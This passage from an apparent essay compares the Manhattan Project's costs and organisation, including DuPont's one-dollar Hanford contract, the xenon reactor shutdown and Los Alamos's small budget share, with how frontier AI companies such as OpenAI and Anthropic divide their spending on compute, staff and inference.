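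DuPont refused to make a profit, but the lawyers needed some fee in the contract, so it was set at one dollar. Groves recalled in his memoir that the government paid the dollar soon after Japan surrendered, and that auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term (reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*). Time's *How to Make a Buck*, from 1950, reports that the government did not pay until that year, so Groves may have embellished the story.

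Patents from the work went to the government. In return, the government indemnified DuPont against any losses or liabilities. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, promised that DuPont would leave the atomic weapons business after the war.

DuPont also wanted complete control of the job. Groves and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, were glad to agree, because it spared them from coordinating a university and a company as equals.

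These terms left nearly all the risk with the government.

| Risk | Who bore it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The plant costs more than expected | Government | It repaid all costs |
| The plant fails or is late | Government | Neither DuPont nor the university guaranteed success |
| An accident harms people or property | Government | It held DuPont harmless, even for its employees' mistakes |
| The plutonium does not work in a bomb | Government | DuPont's duty ended with delivery at the site |
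| Uranium arrives late or impure | Government | The Army supplied the metal |
| The company loses the use of scarce engineers | DuPont | Repaying their salaries did not replace them |

DuPont's contract repaid all its costs, which gave it little reason to economize. Because its fee was only one dollar, it also had little reason to prolong or expand the job. The government therefore relied mainly on the company's concern for its reputation and its wish to return to its own business. Those motives were strong in 1942, but a government could not count on them in a firm that hoped to stay in the field.

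The government owned the Hanford plant and DuPont ran it, an arrangement now called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). A state AGI project could adopt the same arrangement. Before the war, the armed services had mostly either run their own factories, such as the Navy's powder works at Indian Head, Maryland, or bought from private ones. Carlisle and Zenzen find some precedents for GOCO in government-financed plants for naval armor and Army guns. They trace its nuclear version to the 1942 contracts, and the American weapons program kept using it for decades. Universities ran the laboratories under the same arrangement.

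The arrangement also affects the accounts. DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), an internal history of the reactor fuel, notes that no cost record for Hanford or the Oak Ridge pilot plant includes the value of the uranium. The official history's figure of $390 million for Hanford therefore probably leaves out the plant's main raw material, which would fall under "special operating materials" instead.

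### Chicago's concept and DuPont's plant

A Hanford reactor was a block of graphite, 28 feet by 36, with aluminum tubes through it from front to back. Workers filled the tubes with slugs, which were short cylinders of uranium in aluminum cans. The chain reaction that made the plutonium also gave off a great deal of heat, so pumps forced river water past the slugs to cool them.

The reactor could make plutonium only as fast as the water could carry off that heat. The physicists estimated that making each gram would release about 1,000 kilowatt-days of heat, so a reactor running at 250,000 kilowatts would make about 250 grams a day. DuPont planned for three reactors, which could together make 750 grams a day. It assumed that they would run at 75% of capacity and that the chemical plants would recover 80% of the plutonium, so it expected to get 450 grams a day, or about a pound.

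After three months in a reactor, the uranium slugs would contain only about one part plutonium in 4,000. They would then sit under water for two months while their radioactivity fell. Workers would dissolve them in acid and separate the plutonium by remote control, behind seven feet of concrete. As of September 1943, chemists had developed this process using a total of about four millionths of a pound of plutonium.

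The concept came from Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's group achieved the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942, with Greenewalt watching. Eugene Wigner's theory group had been working on a water-cooled design since the summer. But some of Chicago's plans alarmed DuPont's engineers. The scientists intended to run one pilot reactor for a month, let it cool for a week or two, and then take it apart to get the uranium out. A remotely operated saw would cut the metal jacket, and a crane with suction cups would lift off the graphite blocks one at a time. Two senior DuPont engineers doubted that anyone could build the full-size reactor as the scientists had drawn it.

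DuPont's plans also changed several times. Its reviewers first favored a reactor using heavy water, which was too scarce. The early plans for Hanford used helium for cooling and switched to water only after months of design work. The government also ordered the number of reactors cut from four to three.

Formally, DuPont chose the equipment, and the University of Chicago had to approve every major technical decision before the company acted on it. The university kept doing the research, while DuPont applied the results and did its own development work when something at the plant went wrong.

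The slugs are a good example of how this worked. The Chicago laboratory studied the metal and passed its findings to TNX, the division DuPont had set up for the project inside its Explosives Department. TNX turned them into specifications. DuPont's Engineering Department then found manufacturers, including Revere Copper and Brass in Detroit, and the Army delivered the uranium to them. Because of secrecy, DuPont had to place orders before it could tell a manufacturer what the metal was or how dangerous it might be. DuPont's lawyers concluded that the company, acting for the government, was legally and morally responsible for the health of the manufacturers' workers. DuPont had the manufacturers provide masks, medical examinations and, where a contract was long enough to justify it, better ventilation, all at the government's expense. DuPont was therefore making safety decisions for the government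 at factories that neither of them owned.

### The physicists' resentment

Many of the Chicago scientists believed that physicists should direct the engineering. Wigner, who had trained as a chemical engineer, argued that his group's expertise was essential at every stage and that DuPont was too diversified to do the job well. He and Leo Szilard, another physicist at the laboratory, threatened to resign.

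Greenewalt's diary, Johnston's main source, shows that DuPont knew the Chicago scientists did not welcome it. Groves had wanted Greenewalt to serve as Compton's executive assistant, but Greenewalt chose to stay at DuPont and steer the research from there. "We must infiltrate pile design in spite of the fact we aren't very welcome," he wrote, "pile" being the early word for a reactor. He kept most of DuPont's engineers in Wilmington, partly so that the scientists would not intimidate the younger ones, and had a few go-betweens carry information between the two groups.

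The dispute was also about careers. In March 1944 Samuel Allison, the Chicago laboratory's director, explained to DuPont why so few of his physicists would take jobs at Hanford. They regarded the process as a triumph of physics and disliked the prospect of subordinate posts in a company. They saw no world-renowned physicists in senior positions there, and they expected that working at the plant would hurt their chances of a university job. Allison offered to lend his physicists to DuPont instead.

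Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with both groups, remembered almost no friction between them in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, except from young scientists fresh from their doctorates. A diary from the time is better evidence than a memory four decades old, but the two groups did learn to work together. Half of Hanford's physics section came from the Chicago laboratory. The plant's technical department grew to 1,009 people, including 275 engineers and 78 scientists. Their work there would count as a plant cost in the official history's table.

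### The X-10 pilot reactor

The first reactor DuPont built was X-10, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Chicago scientists had wanted it in the Argonne forest, close to their laboratory. Greenewalt insisted on Tennessee because an accident or sabotage at Argonne could have spread radiation over a populous area, and the group planning the reactor threatened to resign over the move. According to Nuclear News (2018), DuPont agreed to design the pilot plant, and the laboratory agreed to check the design and take responsibility for the physics and chemistry, though DuPont was clearly in charge.

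Work began in April 1943, and X-10 was making plutonium by November. Workers unloaded the fuel by pushing new slugs into channels at the front of the graphite block, forcing the irradiated slugs out at the back into a bucket under water. The University of Chicago ran the reactor, and many of its scientists moved to Tennessee to test it and train operators for Hanford.

X-10 was less useful as a model for the big reactors. It initially ran at 1,000 kilowatts, 0.4% of the power of a single Hanford reactor. It was also air-cooled, because an air-cooled reactor was quicker to build and the project urgently needed small samples of plutonium for experiments. So it could not show how river water would behave in narrow tubes under intense radiation, and Hanford's designers could not have waited for its results anyway. DuPont said in the memorandum that it would normally have taken more and longer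 steps between the laboratory and the full plant.

There was no time for a second pilot plant. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* describes how DuPont's engineers had to turn the physicists' ideas into blueprints fast enough to stay ahead of the construction crews. This meant they had to freeze parts of the design before the research was finished. For example, the heavy shield around each reactor needed a hole for every fuel channel. Manufacturers bored the holes at the factory, and adding more would have been nearly impossible once the shield blocks had reached Hanford.

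### Taking the land

The risk of an accident largely determined where the plant went. DuPont calculated that if the cooling water stopped and the safety devices failed, the water left in some of the tubes would start to boil within three seconds. The reactor could then burst and release a cloud of radioactive smoke. The planners therefore wanted no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area. They also needed a large, cold river and a lot of electricity. A search party looked at six places in three western states and picked the land around Hanford, on the Columbia River, with power from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams. Groves approved the choice on January 16, 1943.

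The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the site at nearly 500,000 acres, while the memorandum describes about 620 square miles, or 400,000 acres. The government was buying about a third of those 400,000 acres and leasing the rest to control who could live there.

People already lived on much of this land. The government took it by eminent domain under a wartime law, and some residents had only 30 days to leave, with little compensation, according to the National Park Service. Many landowners challenged the Army's valuations in court, which could raise the price of the land but could not stop the government from taking it. Franklin Matthias, the Army officer in charge of the site, settled cases because the project was shorter of time than of money. The Wanapum, a Native American people who lived and fished along that stretch of the river, lost their home and access to their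 fishing grounds.

To house the workforce, DuPont and the Army built a temporary camp for as many as 51,000 people and a permanent town at Richland for up to 17,500. More than 15,000 African Americans came to the area during the project, and they were segregated at the site. In a later interview, quoted by a reader on the Nuclear Secrecy blog, production supervisor Robert Bubenzer remembered heavy drinking, loneliness and nervous breakdowns, and compared the place to a prison. His account helps explain the high turnover among Hanford's construction workers.

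DuPont released the design drawings for the first reactor, B Reactor, on October 4, 1943, and its engineers drove the first stakes for the building six days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Reactors*. The reactor started up 11 months later. The site's construction workforce had peaked in June 1944.

### The xenon shutdown

B Reactor began operating on September 13, 1944, and the operators raised its power over the following days. On September 28 the power suddenly fell, and the reactor eventually shut down on its own, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. After a few days it could run again.

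John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who was working with DuPont, suspected a fission product, one of the lighter atoms produced when uranium splits. Some of these atoms absorb the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction. Wheeler picked three pairs of fission products that might fit the timing. In each pair, the first atom decayed into the second, which would absorb the neutrons. He, Babcock and a colleague each led a group that calculated the effect of one pair, and the pair that matched the reactor's behavior ended in xenon-135. Xenon had built up while the reactor ran until it absorbed too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue, and it decayed once the reactor stopped.

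The remedy was more uranium, which gave the reactor enough spare neutrons to run despite the xenon. B Reactor had room for it because it was built with more fuel tubes than the original design called for. The memorandum of September 1943 gives about 1,500 tubes per reactor, and the finished reactor had 2,004, about a third more. The National Park Service's *Hanford* supports the latter figure, counting 2,004 gauges in the control room, one for each tube. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* reports that the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 tubes in use.

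Atomic Archive calls the extra tubes fortuitous and says some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Greenewalt says the added capacity saved the project. The program gives most of the credit to his assistant, George Graves, whose colleagues had written a comic poem about his insistence on spare capacity. Physics Today credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, who allowed a one-third margin because that was normal practice in chemical engineering.

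Babcock's account is the most detailed. In it, the worry about fission products came from Wheeler, a physicist, which complicates the story of prudent engineers and overconfident physicists. Wheeler had calculated that fission products would be harmless as long as none had a cross section, the measure of how readily an atom absorbs neutrons, above about 150,000 units. The highest value then known was about 50,000, but xenon-135's turned out to be about 3.5 million.

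Wheeler and Babcock even went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of such an absorber in X-10. The operators had not calibrated their instruments for that kind of measurement, and the visit produced nothing. Babcock decided not to press them, and afterward wondered whether he should have.

Wheeler and Babcock had put their concerns in a letter, and DuPont's technical managers had several times agreed that the matter was important but could wait. The company made the decision when the shield blocks were almost ready to ship. At a Saturday meeting with the manufacturing managers, Babcock argued for extra capacity mainly because of many small design changes, rather than fission products. Holes for instruments and larger safety rods, for example, were reducing the reactor's margin. He compared extra capacity to money in the bank, which they could spend on whatever problem turned up. The managers were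 only half convinced, but they agreed after learning that the change would delay the blocks by about a week. By Babcock's account, they would have rejected it if the delay had been a year.

DuPont deserves credit for leaving room for a problem it could not specify. The memorandum shows that the university and the government had also agreed in writing that by-products might "poison" a reactor and that the design needed some reserve. The size of the reserve was lucky. Xenon absorbed neutrons more than 20 times as readily as Wheeler's limit allowed, and the reactor ended up needing all but about 50 of its channels. An engineer could also reasonably have chosen a margin of a quarter, which would have left the reactor about 75 channels short.

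The tubes mattered less than the usual account suggests. Babcock thought the reactor would have run without them at reduced power, making perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250, with some improvement as impurities in the graphite burned out. One of the speakers in *The Control Room* says it would probably not have run at all. At Babcock's rate, six months' planned production would have taken 15 months, a delay that could easily have kept plutonium bombs out of the war.

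The operators discharged B Reactor's first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day 1944. Chemists had highly purified plutonium by the end of January, and all three reactors were running by February 1945. Radiation later made the reactors' graphite swell and bow, and in August 1945 Worthington warned that the graphite was also losing its ability to conduct heat.

### DuPont leaves

In September 1945, within weeks of the Japanese surrender, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. It agreed to stay only until the end of October 1946. Groves called this most unfortunate for the government, and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, appealed to Carpenter personally, but the company refused to stay longer. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946. The state owned the plant and could hand it to another operator, but it could not make the people who had built it stay.

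DuPont recovered its costs and earned at most a dollar. It gave up any patents, the use of some of its best engineers for almost four years, and possibly a head start in nuclear power, since Greenewalt had speculated in 1943 about using reactors to run the company's chemical plants. But Johnston argues that DuPont had trained a workforce that covered everything from reactor design to operation, which no other American company had. Greenewalt's career does not seem to have suffered. According to the American Institute of Physics, he became head of the Explosives Department after the war and president of DuPont in 1948.

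DuPont returned to weapons work less than four years after leaving Hanford, despite Carpenter's promise to stay out of the business. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the company to build new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina. Greenewalt asked for full responsibility from design through at least the first operation, and for a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work. As at Hanford, the government agreed to repay all costs, pay DuPont a fee of one dollar, and take the patents. DuPont ran Savannah River until April 1989.

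## Los Alamos: the research laboratory's small share

Los Alamos had the job of turning Hanford's plutonium into a weapon. The laboratory accounted for about 4% of the project's spending, but that share does not measure how much it contributed to the project's success.

### A laboratory for the bomb itself

Bomb design was not urgent at first, because nobody had fissile material for a bomb. In 1942 the physics of the weapon was a secondary task of the Chicago laboratory, which spread the experiments over nine universities and institutes. John Manley, the physicist who coordinated them, had to travel around the country because he could not discuss the work by telephone. He and Oppenheimer concluded after about a month that this arrangement was unworkable, according to Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*. By October the project's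 leaders had decided to concentrate the work in one place, and in November Groves chose the site of a ranch school on an isolated mesa in New Mexico.

The Manhattan District history of Los Alamos records an initial plan for about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. The planners accepted such a remote site partly because they did not foresee that the laboratory would grow to many times that size.

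Los Alamos also started with a good deal of equipment it had not paid for. Harvard lent a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and other accelerators came from Wisconsin and Illinois. Universities had paid to train the scientists. Like the Treasury's silver at Y-12, these contributions hardly appear in the project's accounts, so the 4% understates the resources that went into the laboratory.

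The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (February 25, 1943) defined the laboratory's task as the "development and final manufacture of an instrument of war". Oppenheimer's staff had to have a bomb ready for production by the time Oak Ridge and Hanford had made enough fissile material for one. In the spring of 1943, a review committee expected that to take about two years. If the scientists took longer than the plants, the material would sit unused.

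### The University of California's contract

The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, but it managed far less than DuPont did at Hanford. It hired and paid the staff and bought supplies, while Oppenheimer directed the research and reported to Groves. The university had no representative at the site with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the Army commander's.

For most of 1943, no senior university official knew what the laboratory was for. Robert Underhill, the university's finance officer, had to insure it without knowing which state it was in. *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that by February 1943 he had got the Army to tell him it was in New Mexico. That November, Ernest Lawrence came to his office, locked the door, drew the curtains and told him about the bomb, hoping to make him less cautious with money. The university's president, Robert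 Sproul, was never told, and got into trouble for speculating in public that the scientists were working on a death ray.

The Army told Underhill that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. By the end of 1945 it had cost $74.1 million, or about $25 million a year, though this includes construction that the Army arranged separately.

The university held the contract mainly because the scientists wanted it to. Groves preferred a military laboratory, but physicists such as Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi refused to join one. Seidel describes the university contract as a compromise and something of an afterthought, since the Army had already chosen the site, the equipment and many of the people. Under the compromise, the laboratory would be civilian at first, and its scientists would become commissioned officers sometime after January 1, 1944.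 Bacher submitted a resignation effective the day the Army took over, but the Army later dropped the plan.

Groves could requisition generators and take machinists from other war industries, but the scientists he wanted were civilians who could choose their own jobs, and most already had important war work. He had to offer terms they would accept. The government owned both Los Alamos and Hanford and hired contractors to run them. DuPont provided the technical management at Hanford, while the University of California's main role at Los Alamos was to be an employer that scientists were willing to work for.

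Like DuPont, the university meant to leave after the war. Sproul said in 1946 that he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". But Lawrence wanted government money for a new accelerator and persuaded the university to stay on, with only nominal responsibility for the laboratory. The university received a modest fixed payment for its costs and regarded the work as a public service (Pelfrey 2018, *History's Coils*). In 1970 a faculty committee called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". The university had no competitor for the contract until 2005, when it bid with Bechtel and other companies.

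### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The laboratory had planned to use the gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium, and had only a small, low-priority group working on implosion. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that reactor-made plutonium might contain a second isotope that would make it unsuitable for the gun-type design. Tests on plutonium from the X-10 pilot reactor confirmed this. According to the Department of Energy, the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944. Hanford's construction workforce had peaked only the month before, so the government was well into building a plutonium plant without knowing how to use the plutonium in a bomb.

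Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month. Implosion had been the work of one small group, but now occupied two new divisions, one for the design and one for the explosives. On August 7 Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a revised timetable. He promised a uranium gun-type bomb by August 1, 1945, and one or two more by the end of the year. Implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of 1945, but only if the experiments succeeded, which then seemed unlikely.

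The laboratory was short of people, especially physicists. Conant sent as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare, and hired every civilian machinist he could find. The Army added enlisted men, and Hartley Rowe, an industrial engineer, helped the laboratory move from research to production. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design* describes the whole project as moving from "doubtful to probable" between July 1944 and April 1945. The implosion test succeeded on July 16, 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb used Hanford's plutonium less than four weeks later.

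The early work on implosion proved to be cheap insurance compared with the parallel enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* discusses developing several solutions at once as one of two ways to handle problems that managers cannot foresee, the other being trial and error. Los Alamos did both, first keeping implosion as a second method and then experimenting until it worked.

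### Why cost does not measure importance

An input's cost depends on how much of it a project needs and the price per unit, so it can be a poor guide to what would happen without that input. When a project needs every one of its inputs, even a low-cost one is essential. The plutonium bomb, for example, needed both Hanford's plutonium and a design that could use it.

Suppose the plants had an 80% chance of delivering on time and the laboratory had an independent 50% chance. The chance of a bomb would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Raising the laboratory's chance by ten percentage points would lift the total to 48%, while the same increase for the plants would lift it only to 45%. Neither result depends on how much the plants or the laboratory cost. An extra dollar is best spent where it most increases the chance of success, which can be in the cheaper part of the project.

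The importance of a project's inputs cannot be divided into shares that add up to 100%. If the bomb could not have been built without each of two inputs, then each was responsible for the whole outcome in that sense. The cost table is therefore a good guide to what a government would have to pay for and whom it would have to hire, but a poor guide to where the project was most likely to fail. Similarly, researchers' pay may be a small item in an AI budget and still pay for essential work.

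### Was it science or engineering?

Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist, argues in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that building the bomb was much more an engineering feat than a physics one. He says physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer met with a group of theorists at Berkeley. In his account, the hardest remaining problem was enriching uranium, which required engineers, chemists and good project management. Even implosion became a job for precision engineering and electronics once the theory was done, he says.

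The best support for this view is that the theory was not unique to the United States. British physicists had reached their own results, which the Berkeley group used. Germany lacked an industrial program more than it lacked theory. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* points out that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) also puts engineering and construction first, though he says he does not mean to discount the scientists' contribution.

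The opposing view is that money and government power could get the project almost anything except experienced scientists. Tennessee Eastman trained thousands of plant operators in a few months, but nobody could train a research physicist that fast. When Los Alamos ran short of scientists in 1944, Conant had to take them from other parts of the project. Martin and Halina's article also supports this view. They note that refugees from Central Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists in the 1930s, which gave the country an unusual concentration of experts.

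The science was also less complete in 1942 than Jogalekar suggests. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history of Los Alamos, reports that in April 1943 scientists still had no "absolute experimental confirmation" that a bomb was feasible, although they thought failure extremely unlikely. Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, describe a nearly complete lack of knowledge about implosion at the start.

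Martin and Halina argue that the Manhattan Project repaid its funding because it started from well-understood principles, and that a crash program for AGI would be riskier because nobody understands the principles of intelligence. Implosion is a partial counterexample, since the government paid for a crash effort on a process nobody understood and got a result within a year. But the task was narrow, the scientists could test whether they had succeeded, and the government had the uranium bomb in case they failed.

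The evidence on scarcity is also mixed. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, it had the most trouble hiring technical and administrative staff, according to the Manhattan District history. Scientists tolerated the isolation more readily because the work interested them. The shortage of physicists was most serious later, after the laboratory had outgrown its original plan.

Much of this dispute confuses the kind of work people did with how easily others could have replaced them. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who led the explosives work, did something close to engineering, as Jogalekar says, but few people could have done it. The same was true of some people in industry, such as Carl Heussner, who solved the nickel-plating problem for K-25. The project therefore depended on rare experts at the plants and their suppliers as well as at Los Alamos.

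### The plants without the laboratory, and the laboratory without the plants

Without Los Alamos, some of its work would probably have continued at the universities, but more slowly, and Manley had already concluded that such an arrangement could not work. Oak Ridge and Hanford could have ended up making fissile material that nobody knew how to use. More realistically, the laboratory might have existed but failed to make implosion work. Under Groves's timetable of August 1944, the United States would then have had one uranium bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. It would still have had the Hiroshima bomb, but Hanford would have contributed nothing to the war.

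The Los Alamos National Laboratory history suggests that without a way to use plutonium, a wartime bomb might not have been possible. This seems too strong, because the uranium bomb did not depend on implosion and was ready on schedule. The laboratory's work could, however, produce more bombs from the plants' output, because implosion needed less fissile material for each one. After the July test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from the first gun-type bomb into several implosion bombs, as Wellerstein recounts in a reply to a reader. Groves refused because he wanted the bomb without delay.

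Without the plants, Los Alamos could not have produced a bomb. Its scientists would have had only calculations and measurements on tiny samples. They might not even have confirmed the problem with plutonium, since the proof came from material made in a reactor. The nearest real example of a bomb program without plants is Germany's, which an Allied intelligence mission found in November 1944 had not got beyond research. But Germany also lacked a laboratory like Los Alamos, so its failure does not show how much a first-rate laboratory could have achieved alone.

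The plants would also have taken longer to replace. Hanford took 25 months to go from site selection to having all three reactors in operation. Los Alamos took 12 months to go from its reorganization to the implosion test, although it built on more than a year of earlier work. A government would therefore probably have lost more time by neglecting the plants than the laboratory.

### What the records can settle

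The records leave little doubt that the plutonium bomb needed both the plants and the laboratory, and they show what Groves expected to have if implosion failed. But we cannot tell from them how long different scientists would have taken to solve the problem, because the United States ran the project only once.

David Hawkins, who finished writing the official history of Los Alamos in August 1946, states that the whole project's success depended on the laboratory's. He was writing for the laboratory's own records, so he was not a neutral judge, though the dates support his claim about plutonium. He also says he left out most subjective factors, even though he thought success depended partly on skills tied to people's personalities. The history is therefore weakest on how replaceable any particular scientist was.

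Lawrence had known Oppenheimer for some 15 years and was appalled when Groves made him director of Los Alamos. Groves found little enthusiasm for Oppenheimer among the project's scientists, and appointed him after the project's oversight committee failed to suggest anyone else. Oppenheimer turned out to be an able administrator, which surprised both Lawrence and Manley.

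## What a frontier AI company spends its money on

No frontier AI company publishes a cost table like the bomb project's. The nearest substitute combines OpenAI's leaked accounts with outside estimates of how the company used its compute. The best check on it is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic filed this prospectus on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public.

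### OpenAI's leaked accounts

The technology writer Ed Zitron saw OpenAI's audited financial statements for 2024 and 2025 and reports the main line items in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). He says the *Financial Times* independently verified them. OpenAI has not published audited accounts itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It has filed confidentially for an IPO but has put it off until 2027.

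| Item (leaked, audited) | 2024 ($ billion) | Share | 2025 ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.8 | 63% | 19.2 | 56% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 21% | 7.5 | 22% |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 9% | 5.7 | 17% |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 7% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Total | 12.5 | 100% | 34.0 | 100% |

"Cost of revenue" is what a company spends to deliver its product, and for OpenAI that spending is mostly on inference. If all research and development spending were research and all cost of revenue were production, OpenAI's split would be nearly the reverse of the Manhattan Project's, with well over half its money going to research and about a fifth to production.

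However, the research line includes a very large computing bill. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $17.2 billion, or 51% of its total spending. It recorded $10.6 billion of that under research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models, and $6.0 billion under cost of revenue. The documents don't confirm that all $17.2 billion went on compute, but most of it probably did, because press reports separately put OpenAI's cloud bill for the year at $16 billion.

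That leaves $8.6 billion of research and development spending that did not go to Microsoft. It must include the researchers' pay, and it may also include compute from other suppliers. The accounts, as Zitron reports them, don't separate the two.

### Research compute and final training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024. It started from figures that OpenAI gave investors that September and that journalists later saw. These were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of compute for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

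Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, working from outside the company. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model of the period, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. A run with 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, for example, would cost about $400 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into chip time. By these estimates, the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the spending on compute for research and development.

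Combining these estimates with the leaked accounts gives the closest available equivalent to the bomb project's table.

| OpenAI, 2024 | $ billion | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4.5 | 36% | Estimated |
| Final training runs | 0.5 | 4% | Estimated |
| Other research and development, including staff | 2.8 | 23% | Remainder after the estimates |
| Inference | 1.8 | 14% | Leaked, partly projected |
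| Other cost of revenue | 0.9 | 7% | Remainder |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 9% | Leaked, audited |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 7% | Leaked, audited |
| Total | 12.5 | 100% | Leaked, audited |

The staff figure is the least certain. If OpenAI's accountants recorded only that year's $1 billion of the research compute, the remainder for staff and other costs would be $3.8 billion, or about 30% of the total. Some employees work in sales and administration, so no single line covers the full payroll. The inference figure excludes what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

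AI companies use most of their research compute for work such as running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research and development compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, took 9.6% of that compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

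MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of computation is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs and after failures.

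Inference has taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) described OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, nearly three quarters had gone to research and development. The payments to Microsoft suggest a smaller change, with 62% still classified as research and development in 2025. OpenAI may classify some inference differently from Epoch, such as inference for testing models or serving free users. By either figure, research and development still took about half or more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

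### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which describes a draft of the company's prospectus. United States rules require a prospectus to contain audited annual accounts.

For the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million, which together with the revenue implies total spending of about $17 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the compute spent on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free users from the total compute bill. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs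 In Focus* reports how much of employees' pay was in stock.

| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $ billion | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least 5.9 | 35% | Estimated from the filing |
| Compute for free users | at most 0.6 | 4% | Estimated from the filing |
| Serving paying customers | 2.4 | 14% | Filed |
| Stock-based pay | 2.2 | 13% | Filed |
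| Everything else, including salaries and resellers' fees | 5.8 | 34% | Remainder |
| Total | 17.0 | 100% | Filed revenue plus operating loss |

Anthropic's prospectus provides the first published accounts of a company of this kind, but it does not disclose how much the company spent on final training runs, so the split between research and training remains unclear. The accounts do support the general pattern at OpenAI, where research and development used more compute than serving customers did.

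Anthropic's filing also gives some idea of how far to trust estimates based on press reports. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used such reports to estimate that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The compute total of $6.8 billion was only 7% too low, but the figure for everything else was far too low, since the filed accounts show $5.3 billion of spending besides compute. The estimates for OpenAI could have a similar weakness, although leaked accounts at least fix the totals.

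Compute takes a fairly steady share of spending at these companies. It was about 54% at OpenAI in 2024 and at least roughly half in 2025, and 53% at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown of the Hong Kong filings gives 57% for MiniMax and 62% for Z.ai. Staff accounted for 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, the only companies here with a separate staff figure.

Compute is likely to take up a growing share of Anthropic's spending. An amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of that extends as far as 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, about four times what the company would spend on compute in a year at its early 2026 rate.

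### Earlier estimates for single models

Before companies' accounts became available, discussion of AI costs relied mainly on estimates for individual models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini et al., 2024) estimated the purchase price of the chips and networking equipment for a training run, charged the run for the share of the equipment's useful life it used up, and added the cost of electricity. By this method, the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

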